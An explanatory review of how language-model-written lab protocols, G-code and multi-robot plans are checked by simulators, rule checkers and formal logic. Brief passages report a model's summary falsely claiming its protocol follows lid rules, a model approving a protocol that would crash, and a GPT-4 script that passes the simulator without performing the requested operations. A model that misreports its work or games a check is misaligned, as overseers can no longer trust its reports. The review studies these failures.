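| Step | Action | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pipette the ingredients | Plates and tips loaded |
| 2 | Move plate to exchange station | Station empty |
| 3 | Move plate to sealer | Sealer empty |
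| 4 | Seal plate | Plate in sealer |
| 5 | Open thermocycler | |
| 6 | Move plate to exchange station | Station empty |
| 7 | Move plate to thermocycler | Thermocycler open and empty |
| 8 | Close thermocycler | |
| 9 | Run temperature program | Thermocycler closed, plate inside |
| 10 | Open thermocycler | Program finished |
| 11 | Move plate to exchange station | Thermocycler open, station empty |
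| 12 | Move plate to peeler | Peeler empty |
| 13 | Peel off seal | Sealed plate in peeler |
| 14 | Open plate reader | |
| 15 | Move plate to reader | Reader open and empty |
| 16 | Close plate reader | |
| 17 | Read plate | Reader closed, plate inside |
| 18 | Open plate reader | Reading finished |

Six models each wrote a first version of the protocol, and only GPT-5's would have worked. The other five lacked the commands to open the thermocycler at step 5 and the plate reader at step 14. The robot arm would have pushed the plate against the closed thermocycler at step 7. If it had got past that, it would have hit the closed plate reader at step 15.

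In the paper's comparison, only Claude Opus 4.1 left out both open commands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the three Gemini models included them one step too late, although the paper describes all five models as omitting them. In Sonnet's protocol, the arm delivers the plate to the thermocycler, the lid opens, and the next command closes it again.

The prompt gave the models the rule that each machine must be open before a plate goes in. The layout of Sonnet's file suggests that the error came from grouping the commands under headings, with one group for moving the plate to the thermocycler and the next for thermocycling. The open command is at the top of the second group, where it looks natural among the other thermocycler commands, but the plate has to enter the machine at the end of the first group. Sonnet's closing summary even lists "Following all module restrictions (opening/closing lids, proper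 plate orientations)" among the things the file does.

| Model | F1, first version | Simulation runs until a protocol passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.94 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.88 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.88 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.88 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.82 | 3, with the seal still on |

The F1 score here counts correct, missing and extra actions:

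F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + missing + extra)

Opus had 16 correct actions and 2 missing, for a score of 32/34, or 0.94. Sonnet had the same 16 correct actions, but each late command counts as both a missing action in the right place and an extra one in the wrong place. Its score is therefore 32/36, or 0.89, which the paper lists as 0.88. Despite their different scores, both protocols fail at the same move.

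GPT-5's perfect score is better supported here than in the planning stage, because its protocol passed the simulation on the first run. But the comparison covers only one workflow and one first version from each model, all from 2025. In Cell Painting, which needs less coordination between machines, all six models wrote correct robot commands on the first attempt.

The closed-lid error also depends on how the previous run ended. The correct protocol leaves the thermocycler's lid open after step 10 and the reader's lid open after step 18. If the next run began with both lids open, a protocol without steps 5 and 14 would finish without a collision. It would crash only if someone had closed a lid between runs. A rehearsal therefore has to start from the same state as the real machines, or from the least favorable state.

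### Correcting one lid or both

MADSci stops at the first collision, so the first run exposed only the mistake at the thermocycler. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed it correctly and moved only that open command. Their second runs stopped at the plate reader for the same reason, and their third runs passed. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected the mistake at both machines after the first message, so their second runs passed.

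If a protocol contains the same mistake in k places, a model that corrects one place at a time needs k + 1 runs, while a model that corrects them all at once needs two. In this workflow k is 2, so the difference is only one run. It would matter more in a longer workflow, because the simulated robots move at the speed of the real ones.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had more trouble. It misread the first message, introduced new errors, and needed more messages before it found a physically possible sequence.

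A more specific error message, such as "the thermocycler is closed; check every machine that has a lid", could help a weaker model by giving it the general rule along with the particular case. Since the prompt already contains the rule, ordinary software could also insert the missing command, as some household planners do for closed containers.

### Two plates in one reader

Hsu and colleagues also tested whether a model could find such errors by itself. They switched off the simulation and gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a deliberately flawed plan that took two plates through the PCR workflow one after the other and left both in the plate reader, which holds only one. They asked Sonnet to translate the plan into commands and then to review its work for mistakes.

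| Version | First plate after its reading | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Stays in the reader | Reader occupied, closed lids, wrong orientations |
| After first review | At the exchange station | Station occupied, closed lids, wrong orientations |
| After second review | Back on the liquid handler | Closed lids, wrong orientations |

In its first review, Sonnet identified that two plates could not occupy the reader at once and moved the first one to the exchange station. This created another collision, because the second plate had to use that station to change orientation. In the 18-step protocol, a plate stops at the station three times, so a plate left there blocks the workflow from step 2 onward.

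Sonnet's second review also caught this problem, and it revised the protocol to return the first plate to its original position on the liquid handler, which freed both the reader and the station. After one more review, it passed the protocol as ready to run. But the arm would still have pushed plates into closed machines, and some moves still had mismatched orientations that would have caused collisions.

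All the errors Sonnet found were about where the plates were. It missed the ones that depended on whether a lid was open or which way a plate was turned. It may have missed the lid errors because it reviewed the protocol as text, where every move command includes the plate's position but the state of a lid has to be carried forward from an earlier line. This doesn't explain the missed orientation errors, since the move commands also include orientation.

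The prompt may have contributed to the orientation errors. The version printed for the single-plate workflow forbids direct moves between wide and narrow positions, but its sample protocol contains one, from the liquid handler to the sealer. If the two-plate prompt used the same sample, Sonnet was given an example of the error.

Sonnet approved a protocol that would have crashed, which the researchers take as evidence that a model's own review can't replace a physics simulation. But this was one model on one scenario, and the paper doesn't report whether Sonnet would have repaired the two-plate protocol with the simulation switched on. Sonnet was also asked only in general terms to look for mistakes, whereas the self-critique that reduced latent failures in kitchen plans included a checklist.

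Catching these errors did not require a physics simulation either. The machine descriptions already state that a target must be empty, a machine open and the orientations equal. A program that tracked those facts, as VAL does for blocks, would have rejected every version in the table. Simulating physics is more useful for catching collisions that no written rule covers, such as the arm hitting a machine as it moves past.

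### A plate still under its seal

A protocol can pass the simulation and still produce a useless measurement. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's third version of the protocol caused no collisions, but it never removed the seal from the plate. The plate reader accepts both sealed and open plates, so the run would have ended normally with unreliable numbers, which is a latent failure. A researcher noticed the problem and wrote an error message by hand, and the model added the peeling step in its fourth version.

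The English plan given to the model included a step to peel the seal off the plate before the reading, so a simple comparison of the two documents would have revealed the omission. A precondition that the plate reader accepts only unsealed plates would also have caught it, but the machine descriptions contain no such condition.

The contaminated cutting board in *SIMMER* was an example of the same gap, and the remedy is again to record the relevant fact. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a digital twin called VERID that keeps a lasting record of the laboratory's containers, their contents and their arrangement. The record can show, for example, that a lid is blocking access to a well. Each block of commands must pass a simulation before the robots receive it. Such a record could also include a seal, but somebody would still have to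 write the rule that a plate must be unsealed for a reading.

Repair loops can make this problem worse, because the model revises the protocol to pass the check. In *LLMs can generate robotic scripts from goal-oriented instructions in biological laboratory automation*, Inagaki, Kato and colleagues (2023) tested an early loop of this kind in March and April 2023. GPT-4 wrote a script for the OT-2 liquid handler, and the manufacturer's simulator checked it. If there was an error message, GPT-4 received it and wrote a new version, up to a total of five versions.

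The task was to replace the liquid in which cells were growing. With step-by-step instructions, 13 of 22 scripts passed at first and 21 passed after corrections. With only a general description of the goal, 3 of 17 passed at first and 12 passed after corrections, and most of the remaining sessions ended because OpenAI's service was busy. On a longer experiment, however, one script avoided errors and passed without carrying out the requested operations, which Inagaki and colleagues discovered only by reading it.

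PRISM's human review is meant to catch such cases. After the review, a PCR protocol ran on Argonne's real machines from start to finish without intervention. The wells containing the DNA sample gave a strong signal, the control wells did not, and the values were consistent with those a scientist got doing the same experiment by hand.

The simulation does not model liquids, chemistry or biology. In the May 2026 journal version, Hsu and colleagues list some failures it can't detect: air bubbles, incomplete or missed dispenses, liquid in the wrong well, and contamination from a reused pipette tip. Four of them then worked on a system for errors inside the liquid handler.

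### Rules for each kind of experiment

*AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a checker that reads the program for an OT-2 liquid handler before the run and a camera monitor that watches the pipette during it. The checker compares the program with 22 rules about particular kinds of experiment, or assays. The OT-2 does not apply these rules itself and will run any valid program.

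One rule requires a fresh tip between a PCR sample and the control that contains no DNA. A program can break this rule even if every command in it is valid. If the used tip carries DNA into the control, the control gives a signal too, and the experimenter cannot tell whether the signal in the other wells comes from the samples or from contamination.

Another rule concerns the Bradford assay, which measures protein by comparing a sample with standards of known concentration. The program must dispense the standards from weakest to strongest. Suppose a program reuses a tip, and 1% of the liquid in each well comes from the previous standard. If the robot dispenses the standard at 2 milligrams per milliliter and then the one at 0.1, the weak standard ends up at 0.119, which is 19% too high. If it runs the same two commands in the opposite order, the strong standard ends up at 1.981, about 1% too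 low.

A language model receives the rules, the program and a reference guide to the OT-2's commands, and has to name the assay, check each rule and identify the affected wells. These checks are difficult for conventional pattern matching because the fault may not be visible in any one line. For example, a command inside a loop may reuse a tip because of a default setting that does not appear in the program.

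Setty and colleagues tested AEGIS on 24 programs. They took 11 from the manufacturer's tutorials and library as correct examples, and planted one error in each of the other 13. All five language models found all 13 errors. They also flagged two of the supposedly correct tutorials, both of which did reuse tips where they should not have. The researchers counted those two as faulty in their main scores, making 15 faulty programs and 9 correct ones.

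| Model | False alarms with rules | F1 with rules | False alarms without rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 | 0.97 | 3 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 1 | 0.97 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 0.94 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 0.91 | 8 |

The fifth model, OpenAI's o4-mini, also reached 0.97 with the rules. The models' scores differ by only one or two programs, which is too little to rank them. Nemotron-3 Ultra is an open-weight model from Nvidia, so a laboratory could use AEGIS without paying for a commercial model. Nemotron took about 57 seconds per program on a free service, compared with 6 for GPT-4o, but the extra time hardly matters before an experiment that lasts hours.

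Pattern matching with the rules but no language model reached an F1 of 0.74. It missed four of the planted errors and one of the tutorials, and the score implies two false alarms. The models found every faulty program even without the rules, but three of them also rejected eight of the nine correct ones. A checker that rejects so many correct programs is of little use because people will soon ignore it. The rules seem to help mainly by limiting what the model may flag as an error.

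F1 is a generous measure here because most of the programs are faulty. A checker that rejected all 24 would score 0.77, which is higher than pattern matching and just below the 0.79 of the three models with eight false alarms. The scores of 0.91 to 0.97 are clearly better. Under the original labels, which count both tutorials as correct, the best score would be 0.90.

The perfect detection rate shows only that the models can apply rules they have been given, because each planted error breaks exactly one of the 22 rules. Setty and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that AEGIS would detect an error no rule covers. In a smaller test, Claude Opus found all eight errors planted in three programs, plus a contamination they would have caused later. A repair loop with a checker that lists every error at once avoids the extra rounds that PRISM needed for its second lid.

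AEGIS checks the program that runs inside the liquid handler, while PRISM's simulation tracks plates as they move between machines. A protocol could satisfy all 22 rules and still send the arm into a closed thermocycler, so AEGIS does not replace the simulation.

### Watching the pipette

A correct program can still fail if a tip is missing or the pipette releases only part of its liquid. Expensive liquid handlers detect many such problems by measuring pressure in the pipette. The OT-2 has no pressure sensor and continues after a failed transfer, which looks like a successful one in its log. In a self-driving laboratory, software uses each result to choose the next experiment, so the error can also affect later runs.

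AEGIS adds an ordinary webcam. For each well, it compares four images of the pipette tip with images of normal transfers. If the new images look unusual, Claude Opus 4.7, a model that can interpret images, examines them and decides whether to pause the robot. Another mode sends the images of every well to Claude. The table shows how many of five planted failures each mode caught on a real OT-2.

| Failure | Liquid | Only unusual wells go to Claude | Every well goes to Claude |
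|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dispense | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispense | Yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispense | Water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| No liquid drawn | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| No tip | Red dye | 5 of 5 | Not tested |

Water is nearly invisible in a transparent tip, so the monitor is of little use for many ordinary reagents. Sending every well to Claude does not help when the pipette draws no liquid, because the tip is also empty after a successful transfer. Checking every well this way also raises the estimated cost from $1.63 to $10.33 per plate. In a separate test on recorded images, the image comparison alone caught 23 of 36 failures but raised false alarms on 6 of 10 normal wells, so it can't pause the robot by itself. It found only one of six air bubbles.

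In the live tests, the robot stopped about 13 seconds after the failed dispense. That well is spoiled by then, but a pause can save the rest of the plate. The OT-2 pauses only at certain points in a program, such as when it discards a tip. If one tip serves several wells, the robot may reach the next well before the monitor finishes its analysis, which takes about 9.5 seconds. Using a fresh tip for each well avoids this, because the robot can stop before it touches the next well.

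## Machining programs and tool collisions

A milling machine holds a block of material, called the stock, in clamps and cuts it to shape with a spinning tool. A computer-controlled machine runs programs in G-code, a language of short commands, most of which set the tool's next position. Like the OT-2 liquid handler, it runs any valid program, even one that drives the tool into a clamp.

Each word of G-code is a letter followed by a number. The LinuxCNC manual, for free software that controls machine tools, gives the example "G1 X3", which means "move in a straight line at the programmed speed until X is 3". The two basic moves are G00 (or G0), which takes the tool to a new position at top speed, and G01 (or G1), which moves it at the feed rate, a slower speed suitable for cutting.

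An older version of the LinuxCNC manual says that no cutting should take place during a G0 move. The controller doesn't enforce this. The current manual lists only two errors for the command: an axis letter without a number and an axis the machine doesn't have.

A single missing word can be dangerous because LinuxCNC keeps the last type of move in force until another replaces it. Consider these two lines:

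```
G00 X3
G01 X6 F100
```

If a model leaves out "G01", the second line is still valid, but the tool travels to X6 at top speed, through any metal in the way. It also moves at top speed on later lines without a G word. If the model leaves out "F100" and the program has not set a feed rate earlier, the controller immediately reports an error, which is much cheaper than a collision.

### Comparing toolpaths as sets of points

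*GLLM* (Abdelaal, Lokadjaja and Engert, 2025) presents a system that turns a description in ordinary language into G-code. A language model first extracts the dimensions, cutting depth and toolpath from the request. The user supplies any missing values and confirms a drawing of the path. The model then writes the program, which goes through a limited number of repair rounds.

Some of GLLM's checks look for unknown commands, lines after the end of the program, and fast moves while the tool is cutting. Another looks for sideways moves below a safe height during drilling. The last check compares the program's path with the path the user confirmed, using the Hausdorff distance:

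H(A, B) = the larger of max d(a, B) and max d(b, A)

Here d(a, B) is the distance from a point a on path A to the nearest point of path B, and d(b, A) is the distance from a point b on B to the nearest point of A. The Hausdorff distance is therefore the greatest distance from any point on either path to the other path. GLLM accepts the program if this distance is within a set tolerance.

In the published algorithm, GLLM takes the X and Y coordinates from each path, removes duplicate points and compares the remaining points. For example, a user might want a square with corners A (0, 0), B (40, 0), C (40, 40) and D (0, 40), in millimeters.

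| Program | Corners in order | Lines cut | Distance from intended path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | A, B, C, D, A | Four sides | 0 |
| Two corners swapped | A, C, B, D, A | Two sides and both diagonals | 0 |
| Last move missing | A, B, C, D | Three sides | 0 |

All three programs visit the same four points, so the distance is zero for each. A program that cuts the right square at the wrong depth also scores zero, because the comparison leaves out Z. Comparing points along the full lines would detect the diagonals and the missing side, but not the order in which the tool cuts the lines. The Fréchet distance, which compares two paths in their direction of travel, would account for the order.

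Abdelaal and colleagues tested four older models, including GPT-3.5, on six tasks such as milling a hexagon and drilling a grid of holes. When the prompt contained the extracted parameters, two of the models succeeded every time. But success meant passing GLLM's own checks, none of which involve clamps.

### A grid of cells

A checker needs a map of the space around the tool to find collisions. Lee (2026), in *Separation Logic for Verifying Physical Collisions of CNC Programs*, proposes dividing that space into a grid of small cells and labeling each one as tool, stock, environment or empty. The environment is whatever the tool must never touch, such as a clamp. Before the machine runs the program, the checker works out which cells each move needs and rejects the move if any of them is forbidden.

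A second paper from the same month, Lee's *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (2026), connects this checker to a language model. It gives the cells that a move needs as

footprint = path ⊕ tool ⊕ margin

The symbol ⊕ stands for the Minkowski sum, which adds every element of one set to every element of another. The checker places a copy of the tool at each cell of the path, then widens the result by a safety margin on every side. The margin allows for small deviations, such as a tool that bends or a motor that lags behind its commands.

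Suppose the cells are 1 mm wide and a tool moves parallel to the X axis along y = 50. The tool extends 3 cells to either side of its center, and the margin adds 2 more on each side, so the move requires cells y = 45 to y = 55. If a clamp beside the path occupies cells 54 to 60, it overlaps the move at cells 54 and 55, and the checker rejects the move. If the tool moves along y = 48 instead, it requires cells 43 to 53, and the checker accepts the move.

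The result depends on how the checker applies the margin, and Lee's papers differ on this. The second paper treats a margin of 2 as two cells. The first defines it as less than 2, which is only one cell, and its algorithm for translating G-code omits the margin.

| Tool's center | No margin | Margin less than 2 | Margin up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 50 | 47–53, accepted | 46–54, rejected | 45–55, rejected |
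| y = 49 | 46–52, accepted | 45–53, accepted | 44–54, rejected |
| y = 48 | 45–51, accepted | 44–52, accepted | 43–53, accepted |

Lee expresses the test in separation logic, which computer scientists developed to reason about programs that share memory. Its main operator, the separating conjunction P * Q, means that the memory splits into two parts with no cell in common, where P is true of one part and Q of the other. Lee treats the space in the machine as the memory. "The tool occupies cells 45 to 55" and "the clamp occupies cells 54 to 60" are both possible separately, but joining them with * gives a contradiction because both include cells 54 and 55. The logic treats a collision much as it treats two files with the same name.

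Separation logic also has a frame rule, under which a move changes nothing outside its footprint. The checker can therefore prove each move safe by examining only the cells that the move touches.

Lee models a cutting move as a straight line of cells. For a fast move, Lee uses the whole box between the start and the end, because on some machines the axes move independently and the tool may not travel in a straight line. This cautious check can reject safe moves. For example, a fast move from (0, 0) to (100, 60) would fail if a clamp stood at x = 80 to 90 and y = 5 to 15, even though a straight path clears it. LinuxCNC coordinates the axes, so on a machine that uses it this rejection would be a false alarm, and Lee's description of the feedback as "zero-false-positive" is too strong. The program could avoid the rejection by moving along Y first and then along X.

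### Cutting before moving fast

The stock changes as the program runs, so the checker has to update its map after every move. Lee's rules for the two types of move are:

| Move | Cells the tool may enter | Effect on stock |
|---|---|---|
| G00 | Empty | None |
| G01 | Empty or stock | Stock in the tool's path becomes empty |

In Lee's worked example, the workspace is a line of cells numbered 0 to 10. The stock occupies cells 4 to 6, a clamp occupies 8 and 9, and a tool one cell wide starts at 0. The program below begins like Lee's and then moves the tool back through the slot.

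| Line | Cells entered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| G00 X3 | 1–3 | Accepted |
| G01 X6 | 4–6 | Accepted, and cells 4–6 become empty |
| G00 X3 | 5–3 | Accepted |
| G00 X6 | 4–6 | Accepted |

The last line is safe only because the second line has already cut the slot. If the last line ran second, the tool would hit solid metal at top speed. In planning terms, G00 has the precondition that the cells it moves through are empty, and G01 has the effect of emptying the cells it cuts through. Cutting never makes the clamp safe to enter, so "G00 X9" would fail at any point in the program.

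The order of cuts also affects what each later cut has to remove. In *CNCGEN*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the example of two overlapping pockets, where machining one changes how much material remains in the other. They trained a neural network on about 50,000 simulated machining jobs to choose the operations and generate the toolpaths. When they stopped giving the toolpath generator the current state of the stock, the share of fully correct operation sequences fell only from 82.9% to 82.6%, but the F1 score for removing the right material fell from 0.90 to 0.31.

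Both versions still removed most of the intended material. The damage came from cutting in the wrong places, which rose from 0.8% to 1.7% of the finished part's volume. This was a large share of the total cutting because the stock started close to the final shape. A checker that compared only the names and order of the operations would have missed nearly all of the damage. The test used a coarse grid of 4 mm cells, so the figures are of little use for judging fine tolerances.

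Lee's second paper tracks the state of the stock incorrectly because its rule for G01 marks the whole footprint as empty, including the safety margin, where the tool has cut nothing. Suppose the tool from the clamp example cuts one slot along y = 50 and another along y = 60. It removes cells 47 to 53 and 57 to 63, leaving a wall three cells thick. The rule marks everything from 45 to 65 as empty, so the checker would accept a fast move through the wall from one slot to the other.

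Marking only the cells that the tool cuts would fix this, but the margin would then overlap the walls of every slot, so the checker would reject even a fast move straight up and out. A practical version would probably need different margins for clamps and for stock.

### Returning the collision to the model

When a move fails, Lee's system sends the model the original request, the faulty program and an error message. The message contains the line of the failed move, the smallest box that encloses the overlapping cells, and a request for a new path around that box. Lee's sample message also includes a suggestion to raise the tool before moving it sideways.

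This is more specific than PRISM's message about the thermocycler, which gave no location, but the model still has to interpret it correctly. In the clamp example, the box would cover only y = 54 to y = 55. A path with its center at y = 53 would avoid the box but still hit the clamp, because the tool has width. The model also needs the width of the tool and the full extent of the clamp. Lee's system puts both in the prompt and enlarges the clamp by the margin beforehand.

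The loop ends only when the checker has proved that the whole program is free of collisions. It does not check the shape of the finished part. A program that never lowers the tool would pass, much as one of Inagaki and colleagues' laboratory scripts passed without doing the experiment. A program that cuts too deep would also pass, because the grid has no label for material that belongs to the finished part, and G01 may enter any stock. *Formalizing Linear Motion G-code for Invariant Checking and Differential Testing* (2025) applies formal methods to shape in 3D printing by reconstructing the printed object from the program's straight-line moves.

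Neither of Lee's papers measures how well the method works on real programs. The first demonstrates it on short examples like the line of cells above. The second states that the model "rapidly converges on a safe solution" but gives no success rate or number of rounds, and acknowledges that "comprehensive experimental validation remains an ongoing effort". It also leaves a comparison with VERICUT, a commercial program for checking G-code, to future work.

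The second paper does test one component, which reads shapes from design files. Given a standard test part from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, it listed 139 surfaces, with the center and radius of each cylinder. But the list doesn't show whether a cylinder is a clamp, a hole or a rounded corner, so a person or another program would have to identify the clamps.

### What the proof assumes

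The proof applies to the machine as the user described it. If an operator moves a clamp by 10 mm after the check, or fits a longer tool, the proof no longer applies to the real machine. The user also chooses the margin, and Lee gives no method for deriving it from measurements. If the tool can stray by 3 mm, a proof with a margin of 2 mm does not rule out a collision.

Rounding also uses up part of the margin. Lee's method rounds coordinates down to a whole cell, so with 1 mm cells it treats a tool at y = 48.9 as if it were at 48. Smaller cells reduce this error, but the workspace then contains many more of them. A workspace of 600 × 400 × 450 mm contains 108 million cells of 1 mm or 108 billion of 0.1 mm. Lee mentions this growth as a problem for future work.

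A collision check also depends on the clamps holding the workpiece. Hashem Pour, Mahjourian and Nguyen (2025), in *Few-Shot VLM-Based G-Code and HMI Verification in CNC Machining*, asked GPT-4.1 to check this from screenshots of a lathe's control panel. It read the clamp indicator correctly in 11 of 16 cases, but in only 5 when the prompt included worked examples. It was much better at judging whether the accompanying G-code was valid, with 14 correct answers without examples and 15 with them. For something as important as a clamp, a signal from the machine would be a better source than a model's reading of a screenshot.

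### Simulating the cut

Machine shops ordinarily check programs by simulating them. The difference between simulation and logic is smaller than Lee suggests by arguing that simulation provides only confidence in a program, whereas logic provides proof. *MillBill* (2026), a system that plans machining with a language model, includes a simulator that lists all the tool's moves and calculates whether the tool passes through any given point in the stock. The result is exact for the given program, apart from a tiny approximation for curved moves, and needs no grid. Lee's method mainly adds the margin, which covers a range of possible deviations in a single check.

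Unlike Lee's checker, the simulator can also compare the result with the design. It tests 600,000 points on the surface of each part and reports two kinds of error. Excess material is metal that the program should have removed, and another pass can take it off. A gouge is a cut into the finished part, which can't be undone.

*MillBill* uses the simulator to score programs for 100 parts from a public design library. In the paper's own system, the language model chooses operations, tools and cutting parameters, and ordinary geometry software calculates every coordinate. The paper compares this system with agents that have to produce the G-code themselves, usually by writing geometry programs.

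| System | Surface within 0.1 mm | Gouged | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MillBill* with Qwen3.8-27B | 97.4% | 0.54% | 2.1% |
| *MillBill* without a language model | 97.0% | 0.77% | 2.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra agent | 94.3% | 1.50% | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 agent | 83.0% | 4.76% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B agent | 7.9% | 38.99% | 53.5% |

The Qwen agent did worse than leaving the stock uncut, which would have scored 10.6% on the 82 parts for which the agent produced a usable program. With the geometry software, the same model had the best result in the table. But the software did almost as well with a standard plan and no language model, so the model contributed little.

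The agents' errors came mainly from converting coordinates after turning the part onto another side, and from tool offsets. Such a mistake shifts every later cut in that position, so one wrong number can ruin a part. On one part, GPT-6 Astra's program left only 1.1% of the surface within tolerance.

The comparison somewhat favors *MillBill*, which could revise each plan twice after simulation, while the GPT-6 Astra and Opus agents received no feedback and had a budget of $2 per part. But *MillBill*'s first attempts already averaged 95.6%. A second attempt raised this to 97.2%, and a third added only 0.2 points. At a stricter tolerance of 0.05 mm, GPT-6 Astra was slightly ahead, with 90.2% against 89.3%.

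One repair involved a plan that ended with deburring, a light pass that removes sharp edges. The simulation showed gouges over 7.5% of the surface, which would have ruined the part on a real machine. The model deleted the deburring step, and the next simulation showed no gouges and 99.9% of the surface within tolerance.

The accuracy scores don't show how many programs would have broken a tool, because they depend on the final shape. A fast move through metal that has to come off anyway leaves that shape correct. *MillBill* has a separate check that flags fast moves below the top of the stock. As described, this check considers only height, so it would also flag a harmless move through a pocket the tool had already cleared. Lee's rule for G00 handles this case better because it takes earlier cuts into account.

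*MillBill* also leaves out clamps and does not check finished toolpaths for collisions with the tool holder, the wider part that grips the tool. A program could therefore score 100% and still drive the tool into a clamp.

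## Robots and aircraft that share space

A checker can test a milling program against a fixed map because a clamp stays where the operator put it. When two robots share a room, each is a moving obstacle to the other, so a plan that works for one robot alone can fail when both are running.

*Tensor-Coord* (2026) describes robots on a small grid that each ask a language model for a route without knowing the other's route. In its example, robot 1 must go from (0, 0) to (4, 4) and robot 2 from (4, 0) to (0, 4). If both robots alternate sideways and upward moves, both reach (2, 2) on their fourth move.

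| Step | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 2 if it first waits one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (4, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 0) |
| 3 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| 4 | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |

The robots collide at step 3, although a validator like VAL would accept each route separately. The next state now depends on both robots' actions:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a₁(t), a₂(t))

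A model that plans for robot 1 alone leaves out a₂. Formal planning for each robot does not solve this problem. In *EmboTeam* (2026), a conventional planner finds a feasible plan for each part of a job, but the system must still check the plans for conflicts over timing, resources and the state of objects.

Waiting one step prevents the collision only if one robot waits. If both robots get the same error message and both wait, they meet at (2, 1) one step later. Khatana, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning*, avoid this by sending the message to one planner while the other robot keeps its plan. Their checker predicts both robots' positions over time and requires

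‖x₁(t) − x₂(t)‖ ≥ d

at every moment t, where d is the smallest safe distance. If the robots come closer than that, the message gives the place and time of the conflict. In a driving simulator, with two vehicles and a distance of 7 meters, finishing without a collision became harder as the number of places to visit rose from two to nine.

The one-step wait also fails to prevent the collision if robot 1 starts a step late. A safer instruction is to enter (2, 1) and (2, 2) only after robot 1 has left them, because this works however late robot 1 is.

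### Robots that block each other

Robots can also fail together without touching. In a deadlock, one robot might have taken the only welding tool and be waiting for the workbench, while another occupies the workbench and is waiting for the tool. Each took something that was free, but now neither can continue.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models on a classic deadlock problem. Five agents sit in a ring with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and an agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five take the fork on their left at the same moment, nobody can eat. The benchmark counts this as a deadlock immediately, even though the agents could still put their forks down.

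When the agents acted simultaneously, deadlock rates ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that chose at random deadlocked in only 13% of episodes. Identical models in identical positions tend to make the same choice, which causes deadlock, whereas random agents often choose differently.

Gemini had no deadlocks in 20 episodes under a fixed rule that had even-numbered agents reach for the right fork first and odd-numbered agents reach for the left. Under this rule, neighbors compete for the same first fork and the loser holds nothing, so some fork stays free. Three rounds of discussion before each action also brought the deadlock rate to zero, but with only one round the rate was 87%.

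### From a factory rule to an automaton

In a factory, engineers often know in advance which combinations are dangerous. *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (Lim, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues, April 2026) presents a checker for rules that forbid them. GPT-5 writes an assembly plan that lists each task and the tasks that must finish before it can start. The robots may do the tasks in any order that meets these requirements, and may work at the same time.

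A language model also helps translate each safety rule from plain language into linear temporal logic over finite sequences, a version of temporal logic for runs that end. A program then tests the plan against the resulting formulas, whereas *VerifyLLM* only gave its formula to a reviewing model.

In the smallest scenario, two robots carry parts to a shared assembly board. One rule requires the pin to move before the gear. The scenario also has a mutual-exclusion rule, which forbids two things from happening at once. Suppose that this rule forbids the robots from placing their parts simultaneously. The formulas are then

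(¬move_gear) U move_pin

G ¬(place_gear ∧ place_pin)

U means "until" and G means "at every moment". Each name, such as move_gear, is true while that task is running.

Software turns each formula into an automaton, a machine with a few states that reads the events of a run one by one. The ordering automaton begins in the state "waiting". It switches to "satisfied" if the pin moves first and to "violated" if the gear moves first. The exclusion automaton needs only two states, "kept" and "violated".

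Suppose the first plan has each robot pick up, move and place its part, with no dependencies between the robots. The table shows one possible run of this plan, then one of a repaired plan in which the gear can't move until the pin has arrived.

| Plan | Latest event | Gear robot | Pin robot | Ordering | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Gear picked up | Holding gear | Idle | Waiting | Kept |
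| First | Gear starts moving | Moving gear | Idle | Violated | Kept |
| Repaired | Pin arrives | Holding gear | At board | Satisfied | Kept |
| Repaired | Gear arrives | At board | At board | Satisfied | Kept |
| Repaired | Pin placement starts | At board | Placing pin | Satisfied | Kept |
| Repaired | Gear placement starts | Placing gear | Placing pin | Satisfied | Violated |

The plan needs one more dependency, so that the gear robot starts placing only after the pin robot has finished. With both dependencies, no run breaks either rule.

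The checker has to consider every run the plan allows, because one robot may be slower than expected. In the first plan, each robot has three tasks, which gives it three starts and three finishes. The two robots' 12 events can occur in 924 orders, but each robot can be in only seven situations, so there are only 49 joint states. The checker searches these states together with the state of the automaton, which is much faster than trying every order.

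When it finds a violation, it sends GPT-5 the unsafe plan, the broken rule and a sequence of events that leads to the violation. GPT-5 may attempt up to five repairs. Lim and colleagues ran 20 trials of each scenario and compared the results with unchecked plans that GPT-5 wrote from plain-language rules.

| Robots / parts / rules | Rules satisfied without checking | Rules satisfied with checking | Average repair attempts | Average checking time |
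|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 3 / 2 | 50% | 92.5% | 1.8 | 0.1 s |
| 3 / 4 / 3 | 75.9% | 91.7% | 2.2 | 1.5 s |
| 4 / 6 / 4 | 50% | 86.3% | 3.9 | 25.5 s |

The percentages are calculated per rule, but a factory needs plans that satisfy every rule. With four robots, 20 trials with four rules each gave 80 results, of which 11 were violations. Those violations could have been in as few as three plans or as many as 11, so between 45% and 85% of the final plans were fully safe.

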